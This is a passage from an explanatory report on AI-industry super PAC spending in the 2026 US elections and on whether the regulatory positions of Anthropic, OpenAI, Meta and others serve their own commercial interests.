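Both sides of this dispute spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with $100 million. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) named Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI as backers and reported that the group aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. The OpenAI money came from people connected with the company, notably its president, Greg Brockman,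 not from the company itself. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that the network's aims included blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who promoted them.

Meta funded its own committees, which focused on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, part of a network that supports candidates who favour regulation.

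Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept using federal election records. Leading the Future and the Public First network together put $50.7 million into primary races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the analysis. About 42 percent of that, or $21.3 million, went on one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June, the same month OpenAI published its blueprint. Donations from OpenAI's Brockman helped pay for the campaign against Bores, whose law OpenAI wanted Congress to copy. The donations were Brockman's own, so they do not prove that the blueprint was insincere.

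The networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says violates disclosure rules.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that cryptocurrency and AI committees together spent $250 million, and that in competitive races most of the money went to losing candidates. These defeats are weak evidence about voters' views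 on AI testing, since a candidate can lose for many reasons, but they do suggest that legislators have less to fear from the industry's money than the Bores race implied.

### Whose interests the positions serve

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. The charge is weak as a claim about harm to start-ups, because the rules Anthropic supports mostly exempt them, but it is stronger as a claim about harm to large rivals. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and works with outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would add fairly little to its costs. A competitor like xAI, whose framework is cursory, would have to do much more, so Anthropic could gain from such a law even if it didn't harm start-ups.

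The critics also have commercial interests. Andreessen Horowitz would benefit from preemption even if no federal rules replaced the state ones, because any AI company in its portfolio that grew large enough would face the full state duties. Meta had models to release for free, and OpenAI would have benefited directly from the Illinois liability protection it supported.

Everyone in the dispute has something to gain, so pointing this out does little to settle who is right. Positions that would disadvantage their holders in some way are more informative, though each may also benefit them in another.

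| Position | Cost to its holder | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Covers many Claude models that a 10^26 threshold would miss | Also covers large rivals that train efficiently |
| Anthropic opposed the Illinois liability protection | Gives up a defence against lawsuits over catastrophes | A reputation for responsibility |
| OpenAI supported SB 315 | A yearly outside audit | Encourages other states to copy one law |
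| Microsoft proposed identity checks on cloud customers | Expense and perhaps lost sales | Smaller cloud providers would find the checks harder to afford |
| Sacks preferred product liability to approval | Exposes start-ups to judgments that could bankrupt them | No wait before a release |

Anthropic's threshold is the most informative of these. In June, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, Anthropic chose a figure lower than the usual American one of 10^26, which would cover more of its new models. Had it endorsed 10^26, few outsiders would have noticed that most of those models fell below it. This choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic designs rules only to burden others. But the company may still have accepted a modest burden to win customers' trust or to avoid harsher rules after an accident.

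Changes of position are harder to interpret. OpenAI dropped its request for licences as it faced more competition, and Anthropic began asking for compulsory testing as Mythos showed what its models could do and its revenue grew rapidly. Each company may have learned something about the risks or found that different rules now suited it, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

Companies' private requests are better evidence of what they would settle for than their public statements. Anthropic's confidential October draft was more lenient on developers than its published framework, and OpenAI backed the Illinois liability protection before publicly disowning it. The companies may have had innocent reasons, such as winning votes for a bill or supporting a proposal for its other provisions, but both moved towards stricter rules after journalists reported what they had been supporting.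 Requiring companies to publish the bills they draft for legislators would let voters compare those texts with the companies' public promises without having to guess at motives.
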